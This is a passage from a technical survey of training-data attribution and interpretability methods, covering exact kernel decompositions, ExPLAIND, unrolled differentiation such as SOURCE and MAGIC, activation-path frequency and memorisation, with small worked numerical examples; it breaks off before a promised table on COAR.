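where y₀ is the untrained model's prediction, L′ᵢ is how fast the loss on example i rises with the model's output on it, and the integral runs over the whole of training. The dot product of the two gradients is large if changing the parameters to alter the output on xᵢ also alters the output on x. An example therefore contributes a lot if the model was getting it wrong and treated it much like x.

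A kernel machine is a model that predicts by comparing a new input with stored training examples and adding up their weighted similarities. Domingos concludes that a neural network is roughly a kernel machine whose weights are a "superposition of the training examples", and he doubts that deep learning discovers new representations. That doubt seems too strong, because the similarity measure comes from the network's own gradients, which change as the network learns, so it may already contain whatever representations the network has discovered.

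The theorem is approximate for real training because the steps have a finite size. Suppose a model's output is w² and one step moves w from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 4, a change of 3. The gradient at the start of the step is 2, so multiplying it by the step size gives a change of 2. But the gradient rises steadily from 2 to 4 during the step, and multiplying its average, 3, by the step size gives the correct change.

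Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) made the sum exact by using this average in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. They averaged the test input's gradient along a straight line between the parameters before and after each step. They kept the training examples' gradients fixed at their values from the start of the step, because those produced the update. On a small network that sorted artificial data into three classes, averaging over 100 points per step reproduced the outputs to within rounding error. On handwritten digits, the match was poor with one point per step and close with 200.

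### ExPLAIND

Bell and colleagues covered plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that does three further things. It averages recent gradients (momentum), divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's gradients, and shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay). Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extended the exact sum to AdamW. After N steps, the prediction is

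f_N(x) = f₀(x) − Σₛ Σₖ tₛ(x)·uₛ(zₖ) − Σₛ tₛ(x)·rₛ

Here tₛ(x) is the average gradient of the output during step s, uₛ(zₖ) is training example k's part of the update, and rₛ is the part due to weight decay. Each dot product is a sum over parameters, so one can add up the terms for a single layer, a group of examples or a stretch of training.

Because of momentum, an example keeps moving the parameters after its batch has passed. With a momentum setting of 0.9, its gradient still has about 90% of its original weight one step later and 81% after two. ExPLAIND attributes these delayed effects to the example. Updates are also divided by gradient size, and every example in the run so far helped to determine that divisor, but ExPLAIND treats the divisor as given and attributes none of its effect to those examples. The terms still add up exactly, though this omission is one reason why an example's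 total may not show what would happen if that example were removed.

To check the formula, Eichin and colleagues compared its decisions with those of three trained models. With 10 points per step, it matched 99.7% of the decisions of a cat-versus-dog classifier and 99.8% of those of a digit classifier, but only 74.8% of those of a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) that does modular addition. With 100 points per step, it matched every decision of all three models.

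The formula requires the parameters, batches and optimiser state at every step, and it can produce a very large number of scores. A model with a million parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples, would have 10 trillion scores for a single output. Summing before multiplying greatly reduces the computation. For example, to compare layers but not examples, one can first sum the gradients over each batch. Applying ExPLAIND to two small models still took about 20 hours on an H200 GPU, whereas all the training and retraining took less than five hours on part of an older A100. Skipping steps also reduces the computation. On the digit classifier, the 40% of steps that least changed the loss on held-out data could be dropped with little loss of accuracy.

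### What the decomposition showed about two models

The modular addition model was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It is a standard example of grokking, in which a model memorises its training data and only much later starts getting new questions right. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect by about step 800, but it didn't reach 100% on new sums until step 1,939.

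ExPLAIND's scores suggest that different layers drove different parts of this process. The decoder, the final layer that produces the answer, had the most influence during memorisation. The influence of the attention and middle layers peaked next, and the input embeddings became important only later. Eichin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the middle layers learned a general way of representing the sums, and the outer layers then adapted to it.

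They tested this by copying the attention layer and the first middle layer from the trained model into new models and setting everything else randomly. The new models generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Putting the trained model's outer layers into earlier versions of the same model also raised accuracy by over 15%, while other combinations of layers lowered it. This is good evidence for the account of the layers, at least in one tiny model, but these experiments only transplanted components and didn't test the effect of any training example.

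The second case was EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model trained on four trillion tokens. Eichin and colleagues had 37 saved versions of the model but not the full run. They drew a fresh batch of similar text, took one update from each version, and broke down the resulting change in loss. The average change was −0.000605, which the scores reproduced with an average error of about 0.00000004. Computing the scores took about 15 minutes per version on one H100 GPU. Until around step 60,000, most of the improvement came through the multilayer perceptrons. After that, the attention layers became relatively more important.

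These 37 simulated updates are samples from a very long run, so they don't add up to the finished model's predictions. Eichin and colleagues also didn't divide them by training example. The result shows which layers were learning at different times, but not which documents led to a particular output.

### Why an exact contribution is not a removal effect

In the two-step example, the first training example contributed 0.5 to the final prediction of 1.75. If we skip that step, the model predicts 0 when it reaches (1, 3). It is now 3 too low instead of 2.5, so w rises by 1.5 instead of 1.25, and the final prediction is 1.5. Removing the first example therefore lowers the prediction by only 0.25, because the second example's larger update makes up for half of the missing 0.5.

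The difference can be larger when a model has several components. Suppose the output is u·x₁ + v·x₂, with both parameters starting at zero. Training takes one step on the input (1, 0) with target 1, then one on (1, 1) with target 3, again with step size 0.5. The first step changes only u, raising it to 0.5. On the second example, the output is 2.5 too low, so the step raises both parameters by 1.25 and v ends at 1.25. Without the first example, the output would be 3 too low and v would end at 1.5. Removing the first example therefore changes v by 0.25, even though that example's direct contribution to v was zero. A trace that follows only direct contributions to each component would miss this change.

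Even the sign of the estimate can be wrong. If the earlier model wx takes a third step that repeats the first example, (1, 1), it predicts 1.75 where the answer is 1, so w falls by 0.375 to 1.375. Training on (1, 3) alone gives 1.5, so removing (1, 1) from both steps raises the prediction by 0.125. But the contributions from those two steps add up to 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125, which suggests that removing the example would lower the prediction.

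Eichin and colleagues tested whether ExPLAIND's scores could predict the results of retraining. For the cat and dog classifier, with half the data removed, ExPLAIND's LDS was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK (a method that uses compressed gradients from the final model). On handwritten digits, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and generally worse than TRAK, although it scored highest when a single example was removed.

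The ExPLAIND paper notes that its method describes one specific run, while the LDS concerns the average run. This may explain part of the poor result, but in the two-step example, which has no randomness, the contribution is still twice the removal effect. ExPLAIND's scores did better at guiding ablation. Keeping only the highest-scoring 1% to 30% of the digit classifier's parameters gave accuracy similar to that of an established pruning method that retrains the model as it goes. The scores seem to be a useful guide to how a finished model depends on its parameters, but there is little evidence that they can predict how the model would behave if it had been trained without certain data.

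### Differentiating through training

To estimate a removal effect, one has to follow how the missing example would have changed all the later updates. Unrolled differentiation does this. Like an influence function, it extrapolates from a tiny reduction in the example's weight, but it calculates how that reduction changes the parameters at every step. Write c for the estimated change in the parameters. It starts at zero, and each training step updates it by

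c ← (I − ηH)·c + (η/B)·g

where η is the step size, B is the batch size and H is the curvature of the loss on the current batch. The vector g is the removed example's gradient if that example is in the batch, and zero otherwise. The last term is the update that the example would have made, with its sign reversed. The first term carries earlier changes forward and adjusts them for the way later examples respond.

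In the two-step example, g is −1 at the first step, so c becomes −0.5. At the second step H is 1, so c becomes (1 − 0.5)·(−0.5) = −0.25, the true removal effect. In the model with u and v, the curvature between the two parameters turns a change of (−0.5, 0) into (−0.25, +0.25), which is also correct.

For the three-step run, the method predicts a rise of 0.25, twice the true rise of 0.125, because it still includes the removed example's curvature at the third step. Influence functions are wrong about the mean of four numbers for the same reason. So even an exact derivative only estimates the effect of removing data, though the estimate should be good when the removed data makes up a small part of each batch.

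Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this recursion directly. It needs no record of earlier steps, but each pass through training covers only one example or group. Working backwards from the final model covers every training example at once for a single output, and is usually more useful for finding the examples behind a prediction. But the backward calculation needs the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Some researchers unrolled only the last pass through the data, but this can't show the effect of examples seen near the start.

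Bae and colleagues' own method, SOURCE, replaces the full record with a few saved versions of the model. It divides training into segments, typically early, middle and late, and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. It also treats different steps as statistically independent. Under these assumptions, the calculation for a segment of K steps reduces to a formula. In a direction with curvature σ, the formula multiplies the example's average gradient by

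(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

whereas an influence function multiplies it by 1/σ. Take 100 steps with η = 0.1. If σ = 1, both give about 1. If σ = 0.01, the influence function gives 100 and SOURCE gives 9.5. The loss is so flat in this direction that the parameters would need far more than 100 steps to reach the minimum, and SOURCE allows for this.

The formula also helps explain damping. Adding 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here, to the curvature before inverting it gives 1/0.11 ≈ 9.1 in the flat direction, close to SOURCE's answer. Damping can therefore approximate the effect of stopping training after a limited number of steps, and SOURCE's formula suggests a damping term of roughly 1/(ηK).

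Training in later segments can erase the effect of an example used in an earlier one. For each later segment, SOURCE multiplies the effect by e^(−ηKσ). With the same numbers, about 90% of the effect remains in the flat direction and almost none in the steep one. This lets SOURCE handle a model trained on one dataset and then another, whereas an ordinary influence function has to treat the two as a single dataset.

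In tests on models with up to 120 million parameters, SOURCE used six saved versions of the model and had the highest LDS of the five methods compared with one training run each. When Bae and colleagues averaged scores over ten runs, it still had the highest LDS on every task except one image dataset. Its advantage was greatest where influence functions should be less accurate, such as on networks trained for only three passes through the data or on two datasets in turn. In these cases, SOURCE with one run usually beat the other methods with ten. It takes about six times as much computation as an influence function because it repeats the work for each saved version. All the methods were much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

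### Replaying one run exactly

MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, calculates the derivative without SOURCE's approximations. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and, with the seed fixed, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the output.

The calculation works backwards from the finished model. At each step it records how the weight given to each example in the batch affected the output, then passes the output's sensitivity back to the parameters before the step. In the two-step example, the output's sensitivity to w starts at 1. The second example moved w by 1.25, so it scores 1.25. Passing the sensitivity back through the second step halves it to 0.5. The first example moved w by 0.5, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One backward pass therefore gives both removal effects, with the signs reversed. MAGIC stores the parameters from only a few steps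 and recomputes the others by replaying parts of the run.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested it in three settings:

- an image classifier trained from scratch on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10
- GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia
- Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 instructions and answers by training a small set of added parameters

For each model, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma. The best existing methods scored about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than guessing for Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss accurately, while the other methods' predictions were so inaccurate that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same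 graph.

These are by far the most accurate estimates covered so far, but the scores aren't directly comparable with the LDS values in earlier sections. Fixing the seed removes the random variation that lowers those earlier values, most of which come from removing half the data. MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, as expected of a method that extrapolates from a tiny change. They also removed examples at random, which doesn't show how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing the most influential ones together.

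MAGIC's main drawback is that every output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining 1,000 outputs would therefore take as much computation as training the model 3,000 to 5,000 times. For one CIFAR-10 image, the backward pass took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, and the older methods were 20 to 100 times slower. But the older methods need barely any more computation as the number of outputs grows, so they should become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 images.

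The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative drastically. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom modify the procedure, for instance by adding a small constant inside the optimiser's square root, or train for a few hundred steps before the traced part begins. The second option misses any effect of the data used in those first steps. For the same reason, the results on GPT-2 and Gemma cover only the fine-tuning data, not the much larger datasets used to train the original models.

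Replaying a run also requires the full training record, so people who have only the finished model must measure its sensitivity instead, as Wei and colleagues propose.

### When removal shifts a distribution

If an artist asks whether their picture affected a particular model, the run that produced that model is the right one to study. But a developer deciding whether to leave the picture out of the next model wants to know what usually happens across seeds. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several runs would estimate the average effect, but this multiplies the computation required.

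Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that even the average over seeds can miss an important effect of removing an example. Suppose the model outputs 4 for half of all seeds and 6 for the other half. After an example is removed, it outputs 0 for half and 10 for the other half. The average is 5 in both cases, so a score based on the average would be zero, even though the output has become much less predictable, with its variance rising from 1 to 25.

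Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's influence as the difference between two distributions of models, one trained with the example and one without. This can be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every output moves by 4, for instance, the distance is 4. To estimate the influence, they train models with many seeds, use unrolled differentiation to predict how each would change without the example, and compare the original outputs with the predicted ones.

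On a dataset about the strength of concrete, the predicted distributions were closer to those from retraining than the original distribution was. This comparison matters because removing a little data often changes so little that predicting no change would look accurate. In a simple curve-fitting task, the example with the largest effect on the mean was different from the one with the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the example with the largest Wasserstein distance changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between seeds. On handwritten digits, influence functions identified examples that affected the variance but hardly affected the mean, and retraining confirmed the predictions.

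Differences between seeds can easily hide the effect of removing one example. If the removal shifts the average output by a twentieth of the standard deviation between seeds, it would take about 3,200 runs with the example and 3,200 without it just to make the shift twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out tests are noisy, not that the methods are wrong.

They also prove that, with enough training and a suitably shrinking step size, the unrolled estimate approaches the influence function at the local minimum the run reaches, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum. On the concrete data, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions made almost no difference to the predictions. Influence functions may therefore be a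 reasonable shortcut for small models trained for long enough. Training for large language models may stop well before that point, and the experiments don't show how close the two estimates would be for them.

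## How typical a data point's path through the model is

A simple calculation finds the path that an input takes through the model and counts how many examples in a reference dataset, usually the training set, take the same path. It needs only the finished model and the dataset, whereas following an example through training is much more complicated and requires a record of the training run. If few reference examples share the input's path, the model processes that input in an unusual way, and its output for that input might depend heavily on a handful of training examples.

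### What counts as a path

In a rule-based model, an activation path is the sequence of rules or branches that an input triggers. In a decision tree, this is the route from the root to a leaf, and in a forest it is a list of such routes, one per tree. UMNAI's 2023 patent *Behaviour modeling, verification, and autonomous actions and triggers* defines the term more broadly, as any flow of data from a particular input to a particular prediction. UMNAI uses "path trace" for the record of the decisions made along the path.

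In a ReLU network, a data point's path is the pattern of units that are on and off in each layer. Some researchers, such as Satkiewicz (2025) in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, instead define a path as a chain of single neurons, one from each layer, so each input activates many chains at once. For example, if a network has two hidden layers of four units each, and an input switches on two units in the first layer and three in the second, the input activates 2 × 3 = 6 of the 16 possible chains.

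Networks without ReLUs have no exact on/off pattern, but their activations still fall into groups. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run the training data through a trained network, record the activations at several layers, and use k-means to divide each layer's activations into a few clusters. They assign a new input to the nearest cluster centre at each layer. An input with the path 2→5→1 was closest to cluster 2 at the first of these layers, cluster 5 at the second and cluster 1 at the third.

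### Counting paths

The score takes four steps to calculate:

1. Run every reference example through the model and record its path.
2. Count the examples on each path.
3. Smooth the counts, so that a path no example took doesn't get a frequency of exactly zero.
4. Look up the new input's path and report its frequency, or its surprisal, which is −log₂ of the frequency.

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each extra bit means the path is half as common. With 1,000 reference examples, a path taken by 400 of them has a frequency of 0.4 and a surprisal of 1.3 bits. A path taken by two has a frequency of 0.002 and a surprisal of 9.0 bits.

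Without smoothing, a path that no example took would have infinite surprisal. A simple fix is to add a small number α to the count of every possible path. If c of the N examples took a path and there are K possible paths, the smoothed frequency is

(c + α)/(N + αK)

With 50 possible paths and α = 0.1, an unused path scores 13.3 bits, and the scores of the other two paths hardly change (1.3 and 8.9 bits).

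If the input is one of the reference examples, it should be left out of the count used to compute its score. For either of the two examples on the rare path, this leaves a count of one and raises the score from 9.0 to about 10 bits.

### When almost every path is unique

Counting paths is only informative if they repeat. Suppose each of 1,000 examples is equally likely to have any of the on/off patterns of a few units. Five units have 32 patterns, so about 31 examples share each one on average. With ten units there are 1,024 patterns, and about 38% of the examples have a pattern to themselves. With 20 units, far fewer than the thousands or more in real networks, the figure is 99.9%. Nearly every example then has a count of one and scores about 10 bits, so the score no longer separates typical examples from strange ones.

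Clustering reduces the number of possible paths, but many can remain. Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure path complexity as the number of possible paths, which is the product of the cluster counts at each layer. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, 20 clusters at each of 13 layers would have allowed about 82 quadrillion paths. They used only four layers, with 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, which allows 800,000 paths. The images took 28,712 of these. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the images and the top 1,000 covered 47%. The remaining 53% were spread over more than 27,000 rarer paths.

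A path with the average share of those top 100 has a surprisal of 9.2 bits. In the example with 1,000 data points, a similar score meant that only two took the path. Surprisal is therefore hard to interpret without the scores of other inputs to the same model, and a ranking or percentile is clearer.

Simple smoothing also fails when there are many possible paths. With 1,000 examples, 800,000 paths and α = 0.1, it assigns almost 99% of the total frequency to paths that no example took, and the path with 400 examples has a surprisal of 7.7 bits instead of 1.3. The Good–Turing method avoids this by estimating the total frequency of unseen paths from the number of examples that are alone on their paths. If 120 of the 1,000 are, then about 12% of new inputs should take an unseen path. Taking one therefore has a surprisal of only 3.1 bits, so in this model it is weak evidence that an input is unusual.

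Another remedy is to give credit for partial matches. Kroeger and Bindschaedler compare two paths by the share of layers at which they agree. One could score an input by counting the reference examples that match it at three or more of the four layers. If 60 of the 1,000 examples do, the frequency is 6% and the surprisal 4.1 bits, even if none took the input's exact path. This is crude because it treats every layer as equally important. When Kroeger and Bindschaedler had a language model describe groups of images whose paths differed only at the first of the four layers, its labels included "Cool blue hues" and "Warm red-orange tones". A mismatch at the first layer may matter much less than one at the final layer, which is closest to the prediction.

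One can also estimate a path's frequency by multiplying the frequencies of its steps between layers. If 30% of examples start in cluster 2, 10% of those move to cluster 5, and half of the examples in cluster 5 move to cluster 1, the path 2→5→1 gets a frequency of 0.015, or 6.1 bits, even if no example followed the whole path. This treats the path as a Markov chain, which assumes that the next cluster depends only on the current one.

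For ReLU networks, Satkiewicz gives a formula for how much two inputs' paths overlap. It multiplies together the number of active units the inputs share at each layer, then multiplies by the similarity of the inputs. If two inputs share two active units in one layer and three in the next, they share six active chains, each made of one shared unit from each layer. An input that shares few chains with every reference example is unusual, and this holds even when no two inputs activate exactly the same units.

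### What cluster paths capture

A path's frequency matters only if the path reflects how the model reached its output. Kroeger and Bindschaedler first tested this on a network with a known flaw. They trained it to tell cats from dogs using images in which, 90% of the time, cats had a red patch and dogs had a blue one. The network was right on 96.5% of test images patched the same way but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had mostly learned to rely on patch colour.

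With two or three clusters at each of four layers, three paths covered 9,997 of 10,000 images. One path had 4,578 images, almost all with blue patches, and another had 4,572, almost all with red ones. The third had 847 images with patches of many colours, split about evenly between cats and dogs. Its surprisal is 3.6 bits, against 1.1 for each of the other two, so the rare path here was the one whose images lacked the usual cue. Removing those 847 images might make the network rely on the patch even more, or it might change little because the network already relies on the patch almost completely. Kroeger and Bindschaedler didn't retrain the network to test this.

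They also calculated purity, the share of images on a path that belong to its most common class, averaged over paths with more weight on those with more images. Purity was 0.96 with the usual patches and 0.54 with random ones, very close to the network's accuracy in each case.

Faithfulness measures how well the path predicts the network's output. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested it on a network that sorts photographs of celebrities into five classes by hair colour, training a random forest to guess the output from the path alone. With five clusters at the final layer, the forest matched the network on 71% of images using that layer alone and 81% using the full path. Tripling the number of final clusters raised the full-path figure to about 90%, where it levelled off, but also tripled the number of possible paths.

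The fourth measure, path agreement, is the share of cluster assignments that stay the same when the image changes slightly. Shifting the celebrity photographs by up to 5% and resizing them by up to 10% left 78% of assignments unchanged, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 92%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network is fragile. But it also makes path frequency less reliable, because a small change in cropping could move a photograph from a common path to a rare one. With four layers per path, a change in 22% of assignments means that between 22% and 88% of the photographs took a different path, even though the prediction rarely changed.

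Kroeger and Bindschaedler used rarity directly to detect inputs unlike the training data. Their version summarises each layer's activations with six statistics, such as the mean and maximum, before clustering them. It flags an input if too few training examples took the same path. They tested networks trained on faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10 against seven kinds of outside images, including pure noise. For all three networks, the detector ranked an ordinary image as more normal than an outside one 97% of the time. The best competing method reached 94%, 96% and 79%.

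These results are strong, but the rarity of the paths may not fully explain them. If a layer's statistics fall outside the normal range, the detector replaces that layer's cluster with a special marker, which automatically makes the whole path rare, so the range check might account for much of the performance. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also chose the number of clusters using random images from the same collection that supplied one of the seven test sets. Finally, recognising an unusual new input is a different task from estimating the effect of removing an unusual training example.

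### Critical pathways

*Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) describes an earlier method that tried to shorten the path through a network by finding the smallest group of neurons that preserved its output. The method could discard about 87% of an image classifier's neurons without changing the prediction, and the remaining pathways differed between classes.

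Khakzar and colleagues showed that a pathway found by pruning may have little to do with how the original network processed the input. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(a − b), with a = 1 and b = 2, so it is off. If we prune the neuron that supplies b, the unit switches on and outputs 1, and the search may then keep it as part of the "critical" pathway. To show how severe this problem could be, they built a pruning algorithm that deliberately looked for such cases. About 69% of the neurons it kept had been off in the original network. The figure for the earlier method was about 8%, but only with a favourable starting point.

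Khakzar and colleagues instead ranked neurons by their contribution to the output, which they approximated by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. A neuron that is off always scores zero, so it can't enter the pathway. They then generated images that maximised the network's response using only the top 2% of neurons. For a photograph of figs, the pathway selected by contribution produced an image of figs, while most of the pruned pathways produced something close to noise.

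They aimed to explain single predictions, not to measure how common a path is, but the same problem would affect a frequency count. Keeping only the important units is a natural way to make paths coarser. However, if pruning selects those units, the count could describe paths that the original model never used.

### Whether paths settle during training

An example's path through the finished model may differ from the one it took when it had most of its effect. This would matter less if the paths stopped changing early in training.

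Satkiewicz proposes the path stability hypothesis, that each training input has a core set of chains that forms long before training ends. Under this hypothesis, the chains that the input activates later keep changing but stay close to the core set, and the core chains alone produce outputs that correlate strongly with the network's real outputs. Satkiewicz measures closeness with the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared chains divided by the sum of the two set sizes. If an input activates six chains, its core set has four, and three are in both, the score is 2 × 3/(6 + 4) = 0.6.

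This condition is hard for a deep network to meet. Suppose 90% of the active units in each of ten layers stay active between two points in training. A chain stays active only if all ten of its units do, so about 35% of the chains stay active (0.9¹⁰). If the total number of active chains is the same at both points, the F1 score between them is also about 0.35, even though most of the active units haven't changed.

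Satkiewicz's evidence comes from pretrained image classifiers. The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels usually looks like noise. Satkiewicz ran each network normally but, when calculating the gradient, replaced every unit's on/off value with a smooth one that reduces the effect of barely active units. Following these modified gradients quickly produced recognisable features of the target class, which fits the idea of a meaningful core of strongly active chains surrounded by weak, noisy ones. Satkiewicz also cites earlier findings that small subnetworks capable of performing well often emerge early in training, and that the on/off patterns hold most of what a ReLU network learns.

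This evidence is indirect, because images made from a finished network can't show when its patterns formed. A core set that appeared just before the end of training would produce the same images. Satkiewicz describes this part of the work as exploratory and expects the hypothesis to hold only partially. Comparing the patterns in versions of a model saved during training would test it more directly. Even a positive result would apply to only one training run. A removal effect compares two runs, and the example could take a different path in the second.

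### Whether a rare path means a large removal effect

Research on memorisation gives the main reason to expect a connection. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how far a model memorises a training example by comparing models trained with and without it. If 95% of the models trained with a photograph label it correctly, and only 15% of those trained without it do, its memorisation score is the difference, 0.8. The score equals the removal effect on the example's own output, averaged over training runs and with the sign reversed.

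Feldman and Zhang argue that real datasets contain many rare types of example, such as a bus photographed from above, and that a training set may include only one or two of each. The model can't learn to label these examples from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise them. It can then label similar new images correctly. An ordinary photograph of a bus has hundreds of substitutes, so removing it should change very little.

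Feldman and Zhang tested this by training thousands of models on random subsets containing 70% of the data. Each example was left out of about 30% of the subsets, so the same models could be used to score every example. On CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet, high-scoring examples were often atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing them and retraining lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of random examples. Feldman and Zhang also found individual training images that greatly improved accuracy on a particular test image, and the two images usually looked very similar.

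Feldman and Zhang found good evidence that some rare examples have large removal effects. But they did not measure rarity by activation paths, and their memorised examples were not all rare in the same sense. For example, a mislabelled photograph can be ordinary except for its label.

The frequency of a path isn't enough to determine the effect of removing an example that takes it. A simple case is a model that partitions inputs by path and predicts the average value of the training examples on each path. Removing an example changes that average by the difference between its value and the average of the others, divided by the number of examples on the path. Path frequency gives the number of examples but not the difference. The table assumes 1,000 training examples and new inputs that take each path as often as the training examples do.

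| Examples on the path | Surprisal | Gap from the others | Change for inputs on the path | Average change over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 bits | 10 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 1.3 bits | 10 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 9.0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same gap, an example on the rare path has 200 times the effect on inputs that share its path. But only 1/200 as many inputs share it, so in this model the effect is concentrated on fewer inputs and its average over all inputs is the same. A real network shares parameters between paths, so the effects would also spread to other inputs.

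The last row shows near-duplicates. Two almost identical examples can share a path that no other example takes. Their surprisal of 9.0 bits correctly measures how unusual they are, but it poorly predicts the effect of removing one of them. Removing only one changes nothing, as with two documents that state the same fact.

Mislabelled examples can cause the opposite error. Suppose 400 photographs of cats take the same path and one of them has the label "dog". A flexible network can learn to output "dog" for that photograph alone. If trained without it, the network would output "cat", so the removal effect on that output is large even though the path scores only 1.3 bits. Counting paths and labels together would catch this case, because only one of the 1,000 examples has both that path and that label, which gives a score of 10 bits. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found similar mismatches by looking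 at the images on each path. One path contained men with short dark hair whom the network classed as brown-haired, but five of them had the label "black hair". Those labels looked ambiguous rather than clearly wrong, so a rare label can also indicate an unclear category.

Removing an example can also change the paths themselves. In the one-split decision tree trained on four examples, two examples fall on each side, so all four have the same path frequency. Yet the split moves when only one particular example is removed.

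### The missing test

UMNAI's patents attach likelihoods to paths, but for a different purpose. The 2023 patent covers monitoring the likelihoods of potential activation paths while a system trains or makes predictions. It also describes models in which the same input can lead to several sequences of steps, ranked by likelihood. These likelihoods are probabilities of a path given one input, whereas path frequency is the share of a dataset that takes the path. UMNAI comes closer to path frequency when it compares expected and observed behaviour by subtracting one set of path likelihoods from the other. If a system should take a path 40% of the time but takes it 25% of the time, the 15-percentage-point difference could trigger a warning.

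UMNAI obtained another patent, on behavioural prediction and safety assurance, in July 2025, according to Trea's *Matthew GRECH*, a list of one inventor's patents. It appears to have come from a 2023 application with the same title, *Behavioral Prediction and Boundary Settings, Control and Safety Assurance*. The application's claims again include a likelihood for each sequence and a ranking by likelihood. None of them covers counting the training examples on a path or estimating the effect of removing some.

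No published experiment seems to have compared path frequency with the results of retraining. The closest evidence is BoostIn's success on boosted trees, since its scores give more weight to examples in small leaves. But the scores also depend on the example's remaining error, so this success doesn't show how well leaf size alone would predict the effect of removing an example.

A direct test looks practical for random forests, because DaRE can delete training examples exactly. One could record an example's surprisal, delete the example, measure how the forest's outputs change for it and for other examples, and repeat this with different seeds. The test should also include simpler scores, such as the distance to the nearest training example, because a rare path may only indicate that a point is isolated. For neural networks, one could use a set of models trained on random subsets of the data,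 like Feldman and Zhang's, to check whether examples on rare paths have higher memorisation scores, and whether this still holds after excluding mislabelled examples and near-duplicates.

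## Local and global impact scores

A local impact score estimates the effect of one training example or component on one output, and a global impact score summarises local scores over many outputs. Two training examples can have the same average effect but affect individual outputs very differently. For instance, one on a rarely used path through the model may change a few outputs a lot, while one on a common path changes many outputs slightly.

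### Summarising scores over many outputs

Suppose removing an example from a bank model's training data would raise one applicant's credit score by 0.5 and lower another's by 0.5. The signed mean of these local scores is 0, which indicates that the removal would make the model neither more nor less generous overall. Their mean absolute value is 0.5, which measures how much individual results depend on the example, regardless of direction.

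Random errors in the local scores tend to cancel in the signed mean but inflate the mean absolute value. If every true effect is zero and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean absolute score is still about 0.8.

Neither summary shows whether the model would get better or worse. The effect on validation loss, the average loss on examples kept out of training, does show this. It equals the signed mean of the effects on the individual losses, so increases and decreases should cancel. But this can hide harm to a small group. If removing an example raises the loss by 0.19 for 5% of patients and lowers it by 0.01 for the other 95%, the average doesn't change.

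Self-influence is an example's effect on the model's output for that same example. It shows how much the model relied on training on the example to fit it. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score is one version. Covert and Lee (2022) point out in *Instance explanations* that leverage in linear regression is also a form of self-influence, since it measures how far the prediction for an example moves when that example's label changes by one unit.

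Leverage ignores how unusual the label is. Cook's distance, an older global score for linear regression, takes this into account. It adds up the squared changes in all the predictions when one example is removed, then divides by the number of parameters d and the estimated noise variance s². Covert and Lee give a shortcut that needs no retraining:

D = e²/(d·s²) · h/(1 − h)²

where e is the example's error and h is its leverage. In the example with four numbers, h = ¼, d = 1 and s² = 12, so the 10 has a Cook's distance of 0.93 and each 4 has one of only 0.04.

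In neural networks, high self-influence can be a sign of a labelling mistake. Covert and Lee describe an experiment in which TracIn gave high self-influence scores to deliberately mislabelled examples. But a rare, correctly labelled example can also score highly, and deleting it could make the model worse. Self-influence is therefore better for choosing which examples to inspect than for deciding which to delete.

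### Scoring components by ablating many at once

Components can also have local and global scores. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR (component attribution via regression), which estimates how ablating any set of components would change one output. It has three steps:

1. Ablate a random 5% or 10% of the components by setting their weights to zero, and record the model's output on the chosen input.
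2. Repeat this for tens of thousands of random subsets.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were kept.

The regression has the form

output ≈ b + Σ wᵢkᵢ

where kᵢ is 1 if component i was kept and 0 if it was ablated. The coefficient wᵢ is the component's local score, the amount by which the output should fall if the component is ablated. To predict the effect of ablating several components, one adds their scores.

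Shah and colleagues tested COAR on three image classifiers. They defined the output as the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual outputs for new random subsets, averaged over test images. Of the two alternatives, one ablates each component separately and the other estimates the effect of doing so from a gradient.

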